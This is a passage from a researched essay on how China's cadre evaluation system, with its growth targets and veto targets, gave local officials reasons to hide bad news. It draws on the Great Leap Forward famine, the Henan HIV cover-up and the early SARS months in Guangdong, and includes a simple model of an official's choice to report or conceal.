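# Cadre evaluation and the underreporting of SARS by Chinese local officials

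## How Chinese officials were graded and promoted before SARS

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) is a viral pneumonia that was unknown to doctors before the winter of 2002. The first known patient fell ill that November in Foshan, a city in Guangdong province on China's southern coast. Over the following months the virus infected more than 5,300 people in mainland China and killed 349. Officials in Guangdong, and later in Beijing, played the outbreak down while it spread. One explanation is that they were protecting their careers. The Communist Party graded its officials on economic growth and public order, so an official who announced an epidemic put both at risk and could expect little credit for candor. How much this explains depends on how the grading worked and on whether good grades led to promotion, which scholars have disputed for twenty years.

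### Two lines of command

China is a unitary state with five levels of government: the center, provinces, prefectures (mostly large cities with the countryside around them), counties and townships. Each level has both a government and a Party committee. *Centralization vs. Decentralization in COVID-19 Responses* (Lv, Luo and Duckett, 2021) describes the committee as leading the government and the Party secretary as the real chief of the place, above the governor, mayor or township head. The Party also decides who fills the senior government posts. In 2002, Guangdong therefore had a governor and, ranking above him, a provincial Party secretary. Beijing is a city but ranks as a province, and it had its own mayor and Party secretary, separate from the Party Center, the national leadership based in the same city.

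Cadres are party-state officials whom the Party appoints and promotes. Each Party committee controls a list of senior posts one level down, known by the Soviet term *nomenklatura*, and its organization department keeps a dossier on everyone who holds one of those posts. In August 1984, the Party Center's organization department could no longer keep up with the nearly 13,000 positions on its list, so the Center handed most of them to the provinces, which passed many further down. O'Brien and Li (1999), in *Selective policy implementation in rural China*, call the result one-level-down management. A township Party secretary had only the county's leaders to please, and they in turn had to please the prefecture's.

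Specialized offices complicate this chain because they answer to two authorities. A provincial health department is under the vertical authority of the Ministry of Health, which heads the national health system, and the horizontal authority of the province's Party secretary and governor. Lv and colleagues explain that local leaders issue binding orders and that a local official's promotion depends on carrying them out, while superiors in the vertical line have a professional relationship with the official and send instructions that are not binding. When the two conflict, the official normally follows the local leader.

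Suppose the health ministry in Beijing asked a provincial health director for quick figures on a strange pneumonia, but the governor wanted nothing reported until after a holiday. The ministry's request would have been guidance from colleagues, while the governor's wish would have been an order from someone with a say in the director's next job. Even a director of good character and ordinary courage could have withheld the figures.

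Before SARS, according to Lv and colleagues, the health ministry and local health authorities would have taken charge of a health emergency. But disease reports went up once a month, level by level, and the staff who handled them at each level depended on that level's leaders. *State Capacity and Local Agent Control in China* (Edin 2003) cites Yasheng Huang's finding that the local branches of the monitoring bureaus also worked under the governments they monitored. County bureaus had once evaluated the township cadres who worked in their field, but by the late 1990s reform had shifted this task to the township's own leaders, giving them still more control.

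### Contracts, targets and vetoes

The Party began regular appraisals of its cadres in 1979, at the start of the economic reforms. In 1988 its Organization Department issued guidelines for evaluating local Party and government leaders each year, using concrete measures such as industrial output, the output of township and village enterprises, and the taxes and profits passed to higher levels of government. Yearly appraisals began to cover central officials in 1989. National regulations on civil servants followed in 1993, rules on selecting leading cadres in 1995, and interim provisions on appraising them in 1998.

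Much of what outsiders know about how the system worked in practice comes from a few researchers who did fieldwork in the countryside. Susan Whiting found that township and village officials promoted rural industry because both their income and their promotion depended on it. Edin built on that work with seven months of fieldwork between 1996 and 1999, conducting about 150 interviews in twelve counties of Jiangsu, Shandong and Zhejiang, all of them highly developed and coastal. Her sample did not include Guangdong, which was just as rich and also coastal. Because the content of the targets varied from county to county, her details are best read as examples.

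The 1993 regulations named four criteria: political integrity, competence, diligence and achievements. These were vague because they had to apply to every department in the country. One official handbook gave achievements 60 to 70 percent of the weight. For local leaders, achievements were defined far more precisely. Every year the township's Party secretary and its government head signed performance contracts with the county, in which they pledged to meet set targets and took personal responsibility for doing so. Separate contracts covered industry, agriculture, tax collection, family planning and social order. The government head signed for economic matters, and the secretary signed for Party matters.

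These contracts could be very specific. In 1997 the head of a fast-growing township in Shandong promised the county industrial output worth 700 million yuan, sales of 830 million and profits of 54 million. The contract also required the township to spend 20 million yuan on buildings for making 8,000 tons of fire-resistant brick, and 10 million on producing graphite-plated reactors in two of its best enterprises. All of these numbers came from the county's economic and social plan for the year, which the county divided among its townships through the contracts. The contracts also passed down goals from higher levels. When superiors grew worried about export earnings, the taxes and fees that burdened peasants, or the number of complaint letters, new targets appeared in the contracts.

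A township's leaders could not give all of these the same attention, and the county sorted them into soft, hard and veto targets. Soft targets counted for little. Hard targets were usually economic, often came directly from the plan, and affected both bonuses and political rewards. The tax revenue that a township handed to the county was a hard target everywhere Edin visited. Meeting a veto target (*yipiao foujue*, roughly "one vote rejects all") did not earn leaders many points, but missing one canceled everything else they had achieved that year. Personnel decisions were based on performance on the veto targets.

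Family planning and social order were the two veto targets that applied nationwide. One family planning contract, signed by the mayor, set a target of ten births per thousand inhabitants for the township. One social order contract, signed by the Party secretary, ran to 20 pages. Counties decided for themselves what counted as a serious breach of order. In one Zhejiang county, officials could lose credit for a year's work over any of three events: embezzlement of more than 200,000 yuan, violence that killed someone, or a demonstration of more than 50 people.

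The score sheet below uses invented points to show how the scoring worked, but its division between achievements and the other criteria follows the handbook, and its veto follows the Zhejiang rule. Township A had an excellent year, except that 60 villagers gathered outside the government building one afternoon.

| Item | Points available | Township A | Township B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial output, sales and profit (hard) | 30 | 30 | 24 |
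| Tax passed up to the county (hard) | 25 | 24 | 20 |
| Services to farmers (soft) | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Integrity, competence and diligence | 35 | 30 | 28 |
| **Points before any veto** | **100** | **92** | **80** |
| Family planning (veto) | met or missed | met | met |
| Social order (veto) | met or missed | missed | met |
| **Credit for the year** | | **0** | **80** |

Township A would have beaten Township B by 12 points, but because of the demonstration its leaders lose credit for all 92 of their points and rank below B, a plainly weaker township. The rule imposes no penalty for a crowd of 50 but cancels the year's credit for a crowd of 51, so the leaders' ranking can depend heavily on who counts the crowd.

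None of the contracts or targets that Edin describes covers disease control. Some counties may still have had a soft target for vaccination or case reporting, since she was studying political control and did not list every target. But the absence fits what Lv and colleagues say of ordinary times, when local leaders were promoted for stability and growth, not for handling a health crisis well. Nothing in the system's design kept disease off the list. One Zhejiang county that was losing farmland to graves made cremation a veto target, and a county worried about epidemics could presumably have done the same for disease control.

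An outbreak could still lower an official's score indirectly. Closed markets and frightened investors would make it more difficult to meet the hard targets, and a panic might count as disorder. Both effects would come from people learning about the disease, at least in the early weeks, when there were too few patients to reduce a province's output. This is an inference from the rules and was not observed in the fieldwork.

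### What the county knew about its townships

County leaders knew that a township secretary would not volunteer every failing, so they also asked others. Village leaders and the managers of township enterprises attended a yearly "democratic appraisal" meeting, where they filled in anonymous questionnaires rating the secretary and the township head from excellent to incompetent. O'Brien and Li thought these meetings had little practical effect. Edin thought they mattered somewhat more, because interviewees told her that widespread dissatisfaction could lead the Party's organization department to investigate.

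Letters of complaint were the other channel, and one of the county's best sources of information. According to one study she cites, 80 percent of leads on misconduct and financial irregularities came from such letters. But the number of letters was also a target in evaluations. In one Zhejiang county, a township's evaluation suffered if more than 15 percent of its complaints bypassed it and went to a higher office. In one Shandong county, trouble over complaint letters counted as a breach of social order and so could cancel a township's score for the whole year. A township leader there could protect the score by settling the grievance or by making sure the letter never left the township.

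### What a good score was worth

At the end of the year, the county added up the scores and ranked its townships, and cadres' bonuses depended on the rank. In one county of southern Jiangsu, every cadre in a middle-ranking township received a bonus of 4,600 yuan for 1995, and the three leaders got 30 percent more, or about 5,980 yuan. The leaders of the county's top-ranked township received 8,580 yuan. In a Zhejiang township with fewer collective enterprises, the average bonus in 1997 was a little over 2,500 yuan. Bonuses differed between counties because townships paid them from their own enterprise income, not the state budget. In poor areas there might be no bonus. A Shanxi township that came third in its county won 1,000 yuan for the whole government and spent it on public expenses.

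Edin notes that paying by the township's collective rank weakened the incentive for any one cadre. But it also meant that colleagues shared the loss of pay from a bad result. One may guess that a junior official who revealed an awkward fact would have been unpopular with the rest of the office.

Formal grades did little to distinguish most officials from one another. One county graded 357 officials and found 59 excellent, 292 competent, four basically competent and two incompetent. Under the national rules, an official needed two excellent years in a row, or three at least competent, to qualify for promotion, and two incompetent years in a row was supposed to lead to dismissal. Nearly all of the county's officials therefore had grades high enough to count toward promotion. The cap on the top grade did more to distinguish officials. National regulations allowed at most 15 percent of cadres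 to be graded excellent, though some localities permitted 30 percent.

Rank and publicity put more pressure on cadres than the grades did. In one county, the leaders of the three best townships earned the title of advanced leader, but anyone who missed a veto target was ineligible. At its year-end meeting, the county praised the top 15 percent of cadres by name and shamed the bottom 5 percent. Another county published a list of its hundred best cadres in the local press.

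Some successful leaders then received a second post at the next level up while keeping the old one, which one Shandong secretary called a "political bonus." The secretary of the first-ranked township in a southern Jiangsu county, for instance, was also deputy Party secretary of the county. The second post gave the local leader higher rank and a chance to lobby, and it helped the county control and monitor its most valuable township. Counties also moved leaders around. Outsiders ran top-ranking townships more often than weaker ones, and Edin takes this as a sign that higher levels kept the closest watch on the places they cared about most.

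Edin concludes that the party-state could still get what it wanted from local leaders if it pursued only a few goals at a time, whereas many scholars had argued that market reform had weakened the center's control. Local officials kept collecting taxes from peasants even though the center sincerely wanted to lower them. O'Brien and Li explain this mainly by what superiors could measure. Officials enforced tax collection, cremation and birth control, which superiors could check, and ignored the rules against excessive extraction and coercion, which superiors could not easily check. Edin argues instead that the center gave growth a higher priority than tax relief. Growth required local revenue, so the center would have had to make relief its top priority if it really meant to help the peasants.

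The disagreement matters less for disease reporting than it seems, because honest reporting is hard to measure and, as far as the fieldwork shows, was not a priority either. A county with few reported cases may be healthy or may be hiding something. The two accounts differ on the remedy. If measurement was the problem, better information might have been enough, but if priorities were the problem, the center would have learned about failures that it was not prepared to punish.

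Mei (2009), in *Brings the Politics Back In*, leans toward the more pessimistic reading. Mei studied the formal rules and the careers of prefecture chiefs in Zhejiang and Hubei, and found that promotion criteria heavily favored growth and largely neglected other policies. In Mei's account, the central government disliked some of the results but was unwilling, unable and ineffective at imposing sanctions, because it governed through one indirect tool, cadre management, and used it to pursue many incompatible goals. Ordinary people saw bad outcomes locally despite Beijing's good promises, and a folk saying that Mei quotes calls the central government a benefactor and township officials enemies.

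### Did growth decide careers?

Fieldwork can show that a score sheet existed and that officials took it seriously, but not that high scorers were promoted. Edin acknowledges that the link between performance and promotion still needed a statistical test. Economists and political scientists set out to test the promotion tournament hypothesis, which holds that officials of equal rank compete for promotion mainly on measured performance, above all economic growth.

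The best-known evidence for this argument comes from Li and Zhou (2005), in *Political turnover and economic performance*. They tracked the careers of top provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995 and classified each change of post as a promotion, a move at the same rank, or the end of a career. Leaders whose provinces did better economically were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose office. The argument is that leaders who know this will all pursue growth, which would explain China's boom without elections or much supervision. By January 2022 the article had close to 3,000 citations in English and almost 6,000 in Chinese.

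Later results support the hypothesis much less. *Does Performance Competition Impact China's Leadership Behaviour?* (Pang, Keng and Zhang, 2023) compares ten tests of it. They differ in period, in the measure of performance (mostly GDP growth, sometimes revenue) and in what counts as a promotion. The results are grouped below by the level of the officials, with the two studies that cover three levels counted once at each.

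| Level of the officials | Tests in which performance had a significant effect | Tests in which it had none |
|---|---|---|
| Central Committee of the Party | 0 | 1 |
| Province | 2 | 4 |
| Prefecture | 1 | 4 |
| County | 2 | 0 |

This kind of tally is crude because it counts weak and strong studies equally and treats a near miss as a zero, but it does suggest that the link between performance and promotion depends on the official's level. *Does Performance Matter?* (Landry, Lü and Duan, 2018) is the most useful study here because it covers three levels over the same years, 1999 to 2007, which include the SARS outbreak. Growth and revenue helped county leaders win promotion but made no significant difference for prefecture and provincial leaders. The other positive result for counties, from Michael Wiebe, covers the same nine years, so it provides little independent confirmation. Still, the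 pattern is plausible. Pang and colleagues suggest that performance matters more for junior leaders, who have yet to prove their competence, while factional loyalty, access to resources and social control also influence promotion at the provincial level.

The city-level evidence closest to SARS comes from Landry's *The Political Management of Mayors in Post-Deng China* (2003), which followed the mayors of all prefecture-level cities from 1990 to 2000. Landry used an ordered probit, a statistical model for outcomes that have a natural order, such as removal, staying in post and promotion. A city's economic performance had little substantive effect on which of these happened to its mayor. In Landry's view, the Party still controlled the mayors and kept enforcing its key organizational rules, even as it gave lower levels more power over the economy and appointments. Yao and Zhang (2015) also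 found that growth had no significant effect on promotion for city leaders between 1994 and 2008. The one positive result at this level, from Li and colleagues (2019), covers 2003 to 2014, mostly after the epidemic.

At the provincial level, Li and Zhou's result is in doubt even for the period they studied. Tao and colleagues (2010) tested provincial leaders over almost the same years, and again with the data extended to 2002, and found no significant effect of growth. Wiebe reran the provincial test for 1979 to 1995 and found none either. These reruns are not strict replications, because Wiebe had no access to the original data and worked from other records. Still, a result that disappears when other researchers assemble the same careers is weak evidence of how provincial leaders behaved in 2003.

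The main rival to economic growth as an explanation for promotions is patronage. *Meritocracy or Patronage*, a short book on provincial-level officials between 1978 and 2020, argues that leaders who have to survive political struggles need followers they can trust, so they recruit them through personal networks, often at the expense of competence. In its data, officials were more likely to be promoted if they had worked with someone who was now a central leader, while growth did not raise their chances.

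The two answers may conflict less than they seem to. In *Complementary Roles of Connections and Performance in Political Selection in China*, Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim (2013) studied provincial leaders from 1993 to 2009, defining a connection as past work in the same branch of government as a top politician. They found that growth was associated with promotion, more strongly for leaders with such a connection. Pang and colleagues list the published version of this work among studies that found no significant effect of growth. Both descriptions can be right if growth mainly helps leaders who already have a patron. Well-connected provincial leaders would then have been competing in a promotion tournament based on growth.

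Pang and colleagues think that most of these studies address the wrong question. Even if high performers are promoted, that does not mean that leaders work harder as a result, since they can also cultivate a superior, display loyalty or pay a bribe, and each will choose whichever is easiest. An official near the age limit has no time to build up a record of good results. So the three researchers tested behavior directly. They examined whether Party secretaries of prefecture-level cities from 2000 to 2015, who compete for seats on the standing committee of the provincial Party committee, put in more effort if they were in a tighter race.

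The researchers measured secretaries' effort for 2000 to 2006 by the share of the city's budget spent on infrastructure, the quickest way to raise growth. For 2006 to 2015, they used the amount the city borrowed through its financing companies, relative to its GDP. They measured competition for promotion by the ratio of open seats to serious contenders, which excluded secretaries over 57 and those with less than two years in the post, and by each secretary's place in the growth rankings. If there were seven seats to fill, secretaries ranked sixth to eighth were in the "competitive zone", where a little more growth might decide whether they were promoted. Those ranked higher were in a "comfort zone" and those ranked lower were in a "despair zone". If competition for promotion drives behavior, secretaries in the competitive zone should spend and borrow the most.

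The data do not show that the ratio of seats to contenders affected infrastructure spending or borrowing. Its coefficient was −0.508 for infrastructure spending, with a standard error of 0.322 (848 observations), and 0.075 for borrowing, with a standard error of 0.059 (1,221 observations). By the usual rule of thumb, a coefficient should be about twice its standard error to be taken seriously. The results for rankings were also inconclusive. Secretaries in the comfort zone devoted less of the budget to infrastructure than those on the edge, as the hypothesis predicts, but with a coefficient of −0.695 and a standard error of 0.462, the difference could easily be chance. In interviews, local leaders said that performance helps but "has never been the only approach".

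The study concludes that competition for promotion is not a primary motive for better performance. That is slightly stronger than the evidence supports, because the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. Infrastructure spending and debt are also only two of the things an ambitious secretary might work on, and the study leaves out county leaders, for whom other researchers found that economic growth did count toward promotion. Still, the results make it hard to believe that competition for promotion governed everything a city leader did.

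The provincial level matters most for an epidemic in Guangdong and Beijing, and it is one of the levels where the case that economic growth led to promotion is weak. County and township leaders had better reason to believe that their evaluation scores would affect their promotion, but they did not run a province's public response.

All ten tests, however, measure performance by growth or revenue. None examines what happened to leaders after a riot or a missed birth quota, so the debate leaves out the veto targets, the harshest part of the system. The evidence on those targets comes from contracts, regulations and interviews. It is good evidence that the penalties existed and that officials knew of them, but much weaker evidence of how often superiors imposed them, especially on anyone as senior as a governor. Lv and colleagues nonetheless rank stability above growth among the factors that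 decide a local leader's career, and add that a street demonstration is most dangerous to a career when it happens during an important political event.

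## Why officials hide bad news: theory and Chinese cases before 2003

Penalties such as the veto targets are supposed to make officials prevent trouble, but once trouble has started, they give officials a reason to keep quiet about it. Chinese officials hid bad news long before counties drew up performance contracts. During the Great Leap Forward of 1958 to 1961, they reported record harvests while peasants starved. Around 2000, officials in Henan province suppressed news of an HIV epidemic.

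Two terms help distinguish such cases. Upward distortion occurs when lower-level officials omit, delay or falsify information when reporting to their superiors. Outward concealment occurs when officials withhold information from the public, other regions or foreign bodies, whether or not their superiors know.

### Grain reports in the Great Leap Forward

The Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to raise industrial and farm output very quickly, followed a purge. In 1957 the Party invited criticism and then turned on the critics, branding nearly half a million people as "rightists" and sending many to labor camps. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) found that officials made up about 60 percent of the victims in 83 counties whose local histories give a breakdown. People were often branded rightists for criticizing the state's grain policy.

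In 1958, local officials competed to announce implausibly high yields, known as "sputniks" after the Soviet satellite. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) traces these claims through that year's rice harvest. The highest claim rose from about 24 tons per hectare in Fujian as of July 12 to about 450 in Guangdong by September 5. China's average today is around seven. Provincial totals were less exaggerated, but all 22 provinces in the data overstated their grain output that year, by anything from 13 percent in Jilin to 308 percent in Shandong, which reported 50 million tons after a harvest of about 12 million. Guangdong reported almost three times its real harvest.

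The state used the false figures to decide how much grain to take. He and Wu cite an estimate that the state's take rose by 40 percent between 1957 and 1959 while output fell by 13 percent. Officials who had announced record harvests now had to deliver the grain, so they accused farmers of hoarding and ransacked their homes. Estimates of the deaths that followed range from 16.5 million to 45 million. China still exported about 4.2 million tons of grain in 1959 and continued to export grain in 1960, the worst year of the famine.

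Fan and colleagues tried to infer what each level of government knew from what it did with the grain it controlled. Leaders in Beijing decided how much grain left each province. From 1958, provincial officials decided how much to sell back to villages that had run short. The estimates below show how each flow changed for every 100 tons by which a province's harvest fell below its 1955 to 1957 average.

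| Year | Grain the center took out of the province | Grain sold back to villages |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 (floods) | 28 tons less | 22 tons more |
| 1956 (floods) | 29 tons less | 26 tons more |
| 1959 | no clear change | 15 tons more |
| 1960 | no clear change | 11 tons more |
| 1961 | 12 tons less | 5 tons more |

Provincial officials were evidently responding to the famine by 1959, two years before the center did. Fan and colleagues conclude that the center did not know, but a government may also fail to act because it disbelieves what it hears. In July 1959 the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, complained to Mao about the campaign and its false reports, and Mao purged him. A few local officials reported grain shortages that year. The center told them to find their own solutions, and some months later they reported that the problem was under control, although it had worsened. The center therefore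 received some bad news, and its treatment of the people who reported it would have discouraged others.

Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961*, explain the famine without assuming that officials lied. They calculate that the countryside as a whole kept almost three times the food it needed to prevent mass death. They argue that some places kept so little because the government set each region's deliveries in advance. Because verifying a harvest often took more than a year, the targets rested on old figures.

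In Meng and colleagues' worked example, a fertile region normally grows 250 tons of grain and a poorer one 170, and each needs 100 tons to live. The government, which also has to feed a city, takes a fixed 106 tons from the fertile region and 29 from the poorer one. In a bad year both harvests fall by a fifth, so the fertile region is left with 94 tons and goes hungry, while the poorer one keeps 107. In the real famine, death rates were higher in provinces that grew more grain per person, and Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism explains 32 to 43 percent of the deaths. They regard exaggerated reports as an additional cause that would have made the famine worse.

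Fan and colleagues object that the system was flexible enough when the center had good information, since the center cut its demands on flooded provinces in 1954 and 1956. Meng and colleagues note that relief in 1954 was not proportional to the losses. False reports probably raised the targets and delayed relief, but nobody has a reliable figure for the share of deaths they caused.

The evidence that ambition drove officials is weaker than its fame suggests. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, compared provinces whose leaders were full members of the Party's Central Committee with provinces whose leaders were alternates, the next rank down. Alternates had more to gain from promotion, and their provinces took more excess grain. Kung and Chen estimated that political rank alone explained 16.83 percent of the excess death rate. But the American Political Science Review,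 which published the article, later issued an *Expression of Concern* (2023) saying that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, and that the original data are unavailable. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, compared leaders ranked just above and just below the line between the two grades, and still found that rank affected how much grain they took. Ambition may well have driven officials, but the 16.83 percent estimate is too doubtful to rely on.

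Both of those articles measure grain taken, not false reports. He and Wu study the reports more directly, using 1,888 high-yield claims from 865 counties published in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper. They found that counties with more purge victims in 1957 were more likely to make such claims, but the effect is small. Going from 55 victims to 226 raises the chance of a claim in a given year by about two percentage points, and the estimate is only just distinguishable from zero. The result also points to fear of persecution, a different motive from hope of promotion and a much stronger one than fear of losing a bonus. The famine is therefore good evidence that officials will distort reports when the truth is dangerous to them, but weaker evidence about officials in 2003, who risked their careers rather than being sent to a labor camp.

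China concealed the famine from the outside world long after it ended. According to The China Story's *The Mass Line on a Massive Famine* (2014), the prevailing view at a conference of seven thousand cadres in January 1962 was that malnutrition had caused some deaths in isolated districts, mainly because of natural disasters. Scholars abroad first got a clear indication of the famine's scale in 1981, when the demographer Ansley Coale analyzed newly released official statistics.

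### HIV among blood sellers in Henan

In the 1990s, commercial stations in Henan, a poor inland province, bought blood from farmers for its plasma. Staff pooled the blood of several sellers, extracted the plasma and injected the remaining red cells back into them, so one seller with HIV could infect everyone in the pool. Unclean needles spread the virus further. In an opinion article published during the SARS epidemic, Human Rights Watch estimated that at least one million people had been infected. That figure comes from a campaigning organization, and any count is uncertain because officials covered up the outbreak.

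According to the article, Henan officials banned journalists from reporting on the AIDS epidemic and kept AIDS organizations away from villages where people were dying. Police detained and expelled reporters, and confiscated recordings of interviews with villagers. Officials ordered Gao Yaojie, a retired doctor who had publicly criticized the blood trade, not to speak to the press about the epidemic.

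No Henan official had been punished for any of this when SARS broke out. In January 2003 Chen Kuiyuan, the province's Party secretary from 2000 to 2002, became president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. In February Liu Quanxi, the provincial health chief, whom activists accused of aggressively expanding the blood stations, became deputy director of a people's congress committee. Human Rights Watch calls both appointments promotions and argues that other officials learned from them to cover up epidemics. Two appointments are thin support for that claim. People's congress committees often take in officials who are close to retirement, and the article gives no evidence that either man owed his post to the cover-up, though it does show that hiding an epidemic did not have to end an official's career.

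Human Rights Watch thinks officials kept quiet because news of AIDS might have frightened investors away from a poor province. This is plausible and fits an evaluation system that rewarded growth, but it is an inference. It is also unclear from the article how much Henan's leaders told Beijing, so the case is better evidence that officials hid bad news from outsiders than that they misled their superiors. Silence was safer because untreated HIV usually takes years to cause serious illness, and an official who promoted a blood station could expect to have changed jobs before the sellers began to die.

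### What is lost between levels

Officials also hide bad news outside China and in non-communist systems. The economist Gordon Tullock argued in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) that large hierarchies routinely lose information. A superior cannot take in everything that subordinates know, so each level summarizes, and the losses accumulate on the way up. Anthony Downs, another economist, added in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967) that officials bias what they report by passing on what reflects well on them and playing down the rest.

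When officials at each level of government withhold a little bad news, the losses compound. China has five levels of government, so news from a township must be passed up four times to reach the center. If officials pass on 80 percent of the bad news each time, the center receives 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41 percent of it. At 90 percent it would receive 66 percent, and at 50 percent only about 6. The center can therefore miss most of the bad news without any official being especially dishonest, since someone who passes on four-fifths of it may feel candid.

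Exaggeration multiplies in the same way. He and Wu cite an estimate that reported national grain output in 1958 was 88 percent too high. An overstatement of only 17 percent at each of four hand-offs would produce an error that large. The actual figure arose differently, since some of the wildest claims came from the villages.

The arithmetic treats every hand-off as identical and independent, but real hand-offs differ and can affect one another. A governor who wants to avoid trouble may silence all the prefectures and counties below at once, while a superior who badly wants a particular piece of information can ask for it specifically. Information that officials leave out of their reports may also still exist. During the Great Leap Forward, Xue Muqiao, the head of the national statistics bureau, advised provincial bureaus to report whatever farm statistics would please their provincial leaders,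 but to keep the genuine figures in case the central government later asked for them.

One of the defenses Downs discussed is to discount subordinates' reports by the amount they usually exaggerate. Mao's government tried this in November 1958, when Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of agriculture, estimated the year's harvest at 425 million tons after allowing for local exaggeration and guaranteed at least 375 million. A later recalculation put it at 200 million. Fan and colleagues contrast this with the economist Canice Prendergast's 1993 theory of "yes men," in which subordinates who are judged subjectively tell their boss what he already believes, but a rational boss allows for the flattery and is not systematically misled. Mao wanted to believe in the harvest, and his officials allowed for far too little exaggeration.

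Another defense is to bypass the reporting chain, so that information passes through one person instead of several. Late in 1960 Mao learned of mass starvation in Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where at least a million people had died between October 1959 and April 1960. He then asked his security guards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. Liu Shaoqi, the Party's second-ranking leader, spent two months in his native Hunan in early 1961 and learned how false the harvest reports had been, but by then most of the victims were dead.

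### Measured work and outside checks

A 1991 article by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on workers with several tasks helps explain why an official would neglect a problem in the first place, which biased summaries do not explain. If an employer can measure only some tasks and pays for those, a sensible worker shifts effort toward them and neglects the rest. Stronger rewards make the neglect worse. The employer may therefore do better to pay a flat wage than to reward only the tasks it can measure.

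A county that graded its townships on output, tax and births was in much the same position as that employer. Finding and reporting disease takes staff and money that could go toward a hard target, so the theory predicts weak disease surveillance rather than concealment. An official who already has the case reports saves almost no effort by withholding them, and will do so only if sending them on has some other disadvantage.

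Who measures performance also matters. During the Great Leap Forward, Beijing judged local officials by harvests that those officials reported themselves. Which way they lied depended on what the report was for. Meng and colleagues note that before 1958 local leaders had often understated production so that the state would take less and leave more for their villages or themselves. When a large harvest became proof of loyalty, they overstated it.

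An outsider with no stake in the report could have corrected either lie. The political scientist Susan Shirk argued in *The Political Logic of Economic Reform in China* (1993) that Chinese superiors mostly lacked such outsiders. According to the summary of her argument in the Institute of Medicine's *The SARS Epidemic and Its Aftermath in China* (2004), officials everywhere distort what they report to their superiors, but in democracies citizens' groups monitor administrators and can raise the alarm. Chinese citizens had no such power, so lower officials could deceive higher ones more easily. A free press and contested elections provide this check without relying on officials to take the risk of speaking up.

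The famine is an extreme example. The state had closed the private grain markets, so no rise in prices revealed the shortage. Newspapers printed the inflated harvest reports known as sputniks, and local officials staged what visiting leaders saw on inspection tours. In Henan forty years later, some reporters, doctors and charities were willing to speak, and officials had to work to silence them.

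Outside checks are not a complete remedy. Fan and colleagues point to Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank, whose chief executive dismissed two dissenting chief risk managers before it went bankrupt in 2008, despite a free press and a share price that moved every day. Shirk's argument supports the view that outside checks reduce concealment without eliminating it, and it applies best to facts that ordinary people can see for themselves. Villagers know when they are hungry, but they are much less likely to notice that a dozen cases of pneumonia in three hospitals have the same unknown cause.

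### A simple reporting decision

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how these pressures combine. An official learns of some trouble, such as a cluster of strange illnesses, and must either report it or hide it. Reporting brings a certain loss, R, from blame, lost credit and angry superiors. An official who hides the trouble loses nothing unless it grows, which has probability g. If it grows, superiors trace the silence to the official with probability q, and the official then loses D. The expected loss from hiding is g × q × D, and the official hides the trouble when that is less than R.

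| Situation | R | g | q | D | Expected cost of hiding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 10 | 1.5 | Hide |
| Silence easier to trace | 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 10 | 2.4 | Report |
| Both penalties doubled | 4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20 | 3.0 | Hide |
| Late report, silence easy to trace | 3.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 10 | 2.4 | Hide |
| The same, with the trouble spreading | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 10 | 4.0 | Report |

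In the starting case, the official hides bad news even though the penalty for a discovered cover-up is five times the loss from reporting honestly, because that loss is certain and the penalty comes only 15 percent of the time. The official reports once q, the chance that the cover-up is traced to them, exceeds two-thirds, so raising q from 0.5 to 0.8 reverses the choice. In Henan, the delay between infection and illness encouraged hiding because it lowered q for any official who expected to move on.

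Punishing outbreaks and cover-ups more harshly in the same proportion does not make officials more honest, because only the ratio of R to D matters. The veto targets seem to encourage concealment even more. If an official loses a year's credit for an unruly crowd whether the county hears of it from the official or from someone else, then D is no larger than R, and hiding is the better choice whenever there is any chance of getting away with it. Only an extra penalty for concealment, or some leniency for officials who report, can change that.

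Delay also encourages further delay. An official who waits three weeks to report must reveal his silence as well as the original trouble, so R goes up. In the fourth row of the table, R has risen to 3.5, and the official keeps hiding the trouble even at the level of tracing that would have led him to report it promptly at the start. The officials who launched grain sputniks were in this position, since an honest figure in 1959 would have exposed the false one from 1958.

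Officials stop hiding the trouble when it becomes so likely to spread that concealment looks hopeless, as in the last row. In such a system, reports tend to arrive late, when they are least useful. Superiors could get them sooner by promising leniency for late reports, but that would also reduce the expected penalty for staying silent in the first weeks.

The model leaves out conscience and professional duty, and the people who fall ill affect the official's calculation only if their illness is traced back. It assumes that the official knows what is happening, but a doctor may mistake an unfamiliar pneumonia for a familiar one, and leaders during the Leap may really have expected a good harvest. It allows only two choices, although an official can also report half the cases or tell a superior in private. It also leaves out the help that a report might bring, which for some officials would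 be the main reason to report.

Some of these omissions show up in the cases. The provincial officials who hid the famine from Beijing in 1959 also released grain from local stores to feed starving villages, often without telling the center, and risked punishment if it found out. They cared about the villagers even though they feared for their own positions, but the need to avoid notice limited how much grain they could release. Gao Yaojie spoke about Henan's blood trade although she had nothing obvious to gain and a good deal to lose.

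## What Guangdong and Beijing reported and withheld, November 2002 to April 2003

Doctors in Guangdong noticed SARS fairly early and told their superiors. The first known patient fell ill on November 16, 2002, and by mid-December health workers in the province knew they were seeing a strange disease. But officials told the public nothing until February 10, 2003, and people in Beijing did not learn the size of their own outbreak until April 20. Yanzhong Huang, a political scientist, wrote the fullest account of these months for the Institute of Medicine. He relied largely on Chinese and foreign newspapers, so several of his statements about what officials knew or intended come from reporters and their sources.

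### What Guangdong told the ministry

On January 2, 2003, a team of experts went to Heyuan, a city northeast of the provincial capital, Guangzhou. Two patients there had infected several health workers, and the team concluded that a virus was responsible. A doctor in Guangzhou who was treating a patient from Heyuan reported the disease to the local anti-epidemic station, which dealt with infectious diseases. Huang has no document showing that the station then told the provincial health bureau, or that the bureau told the Ministry of Health in Beijing. He infers both reports from the arrival of the ministry's first team of experts in Guangzhou on January 20.

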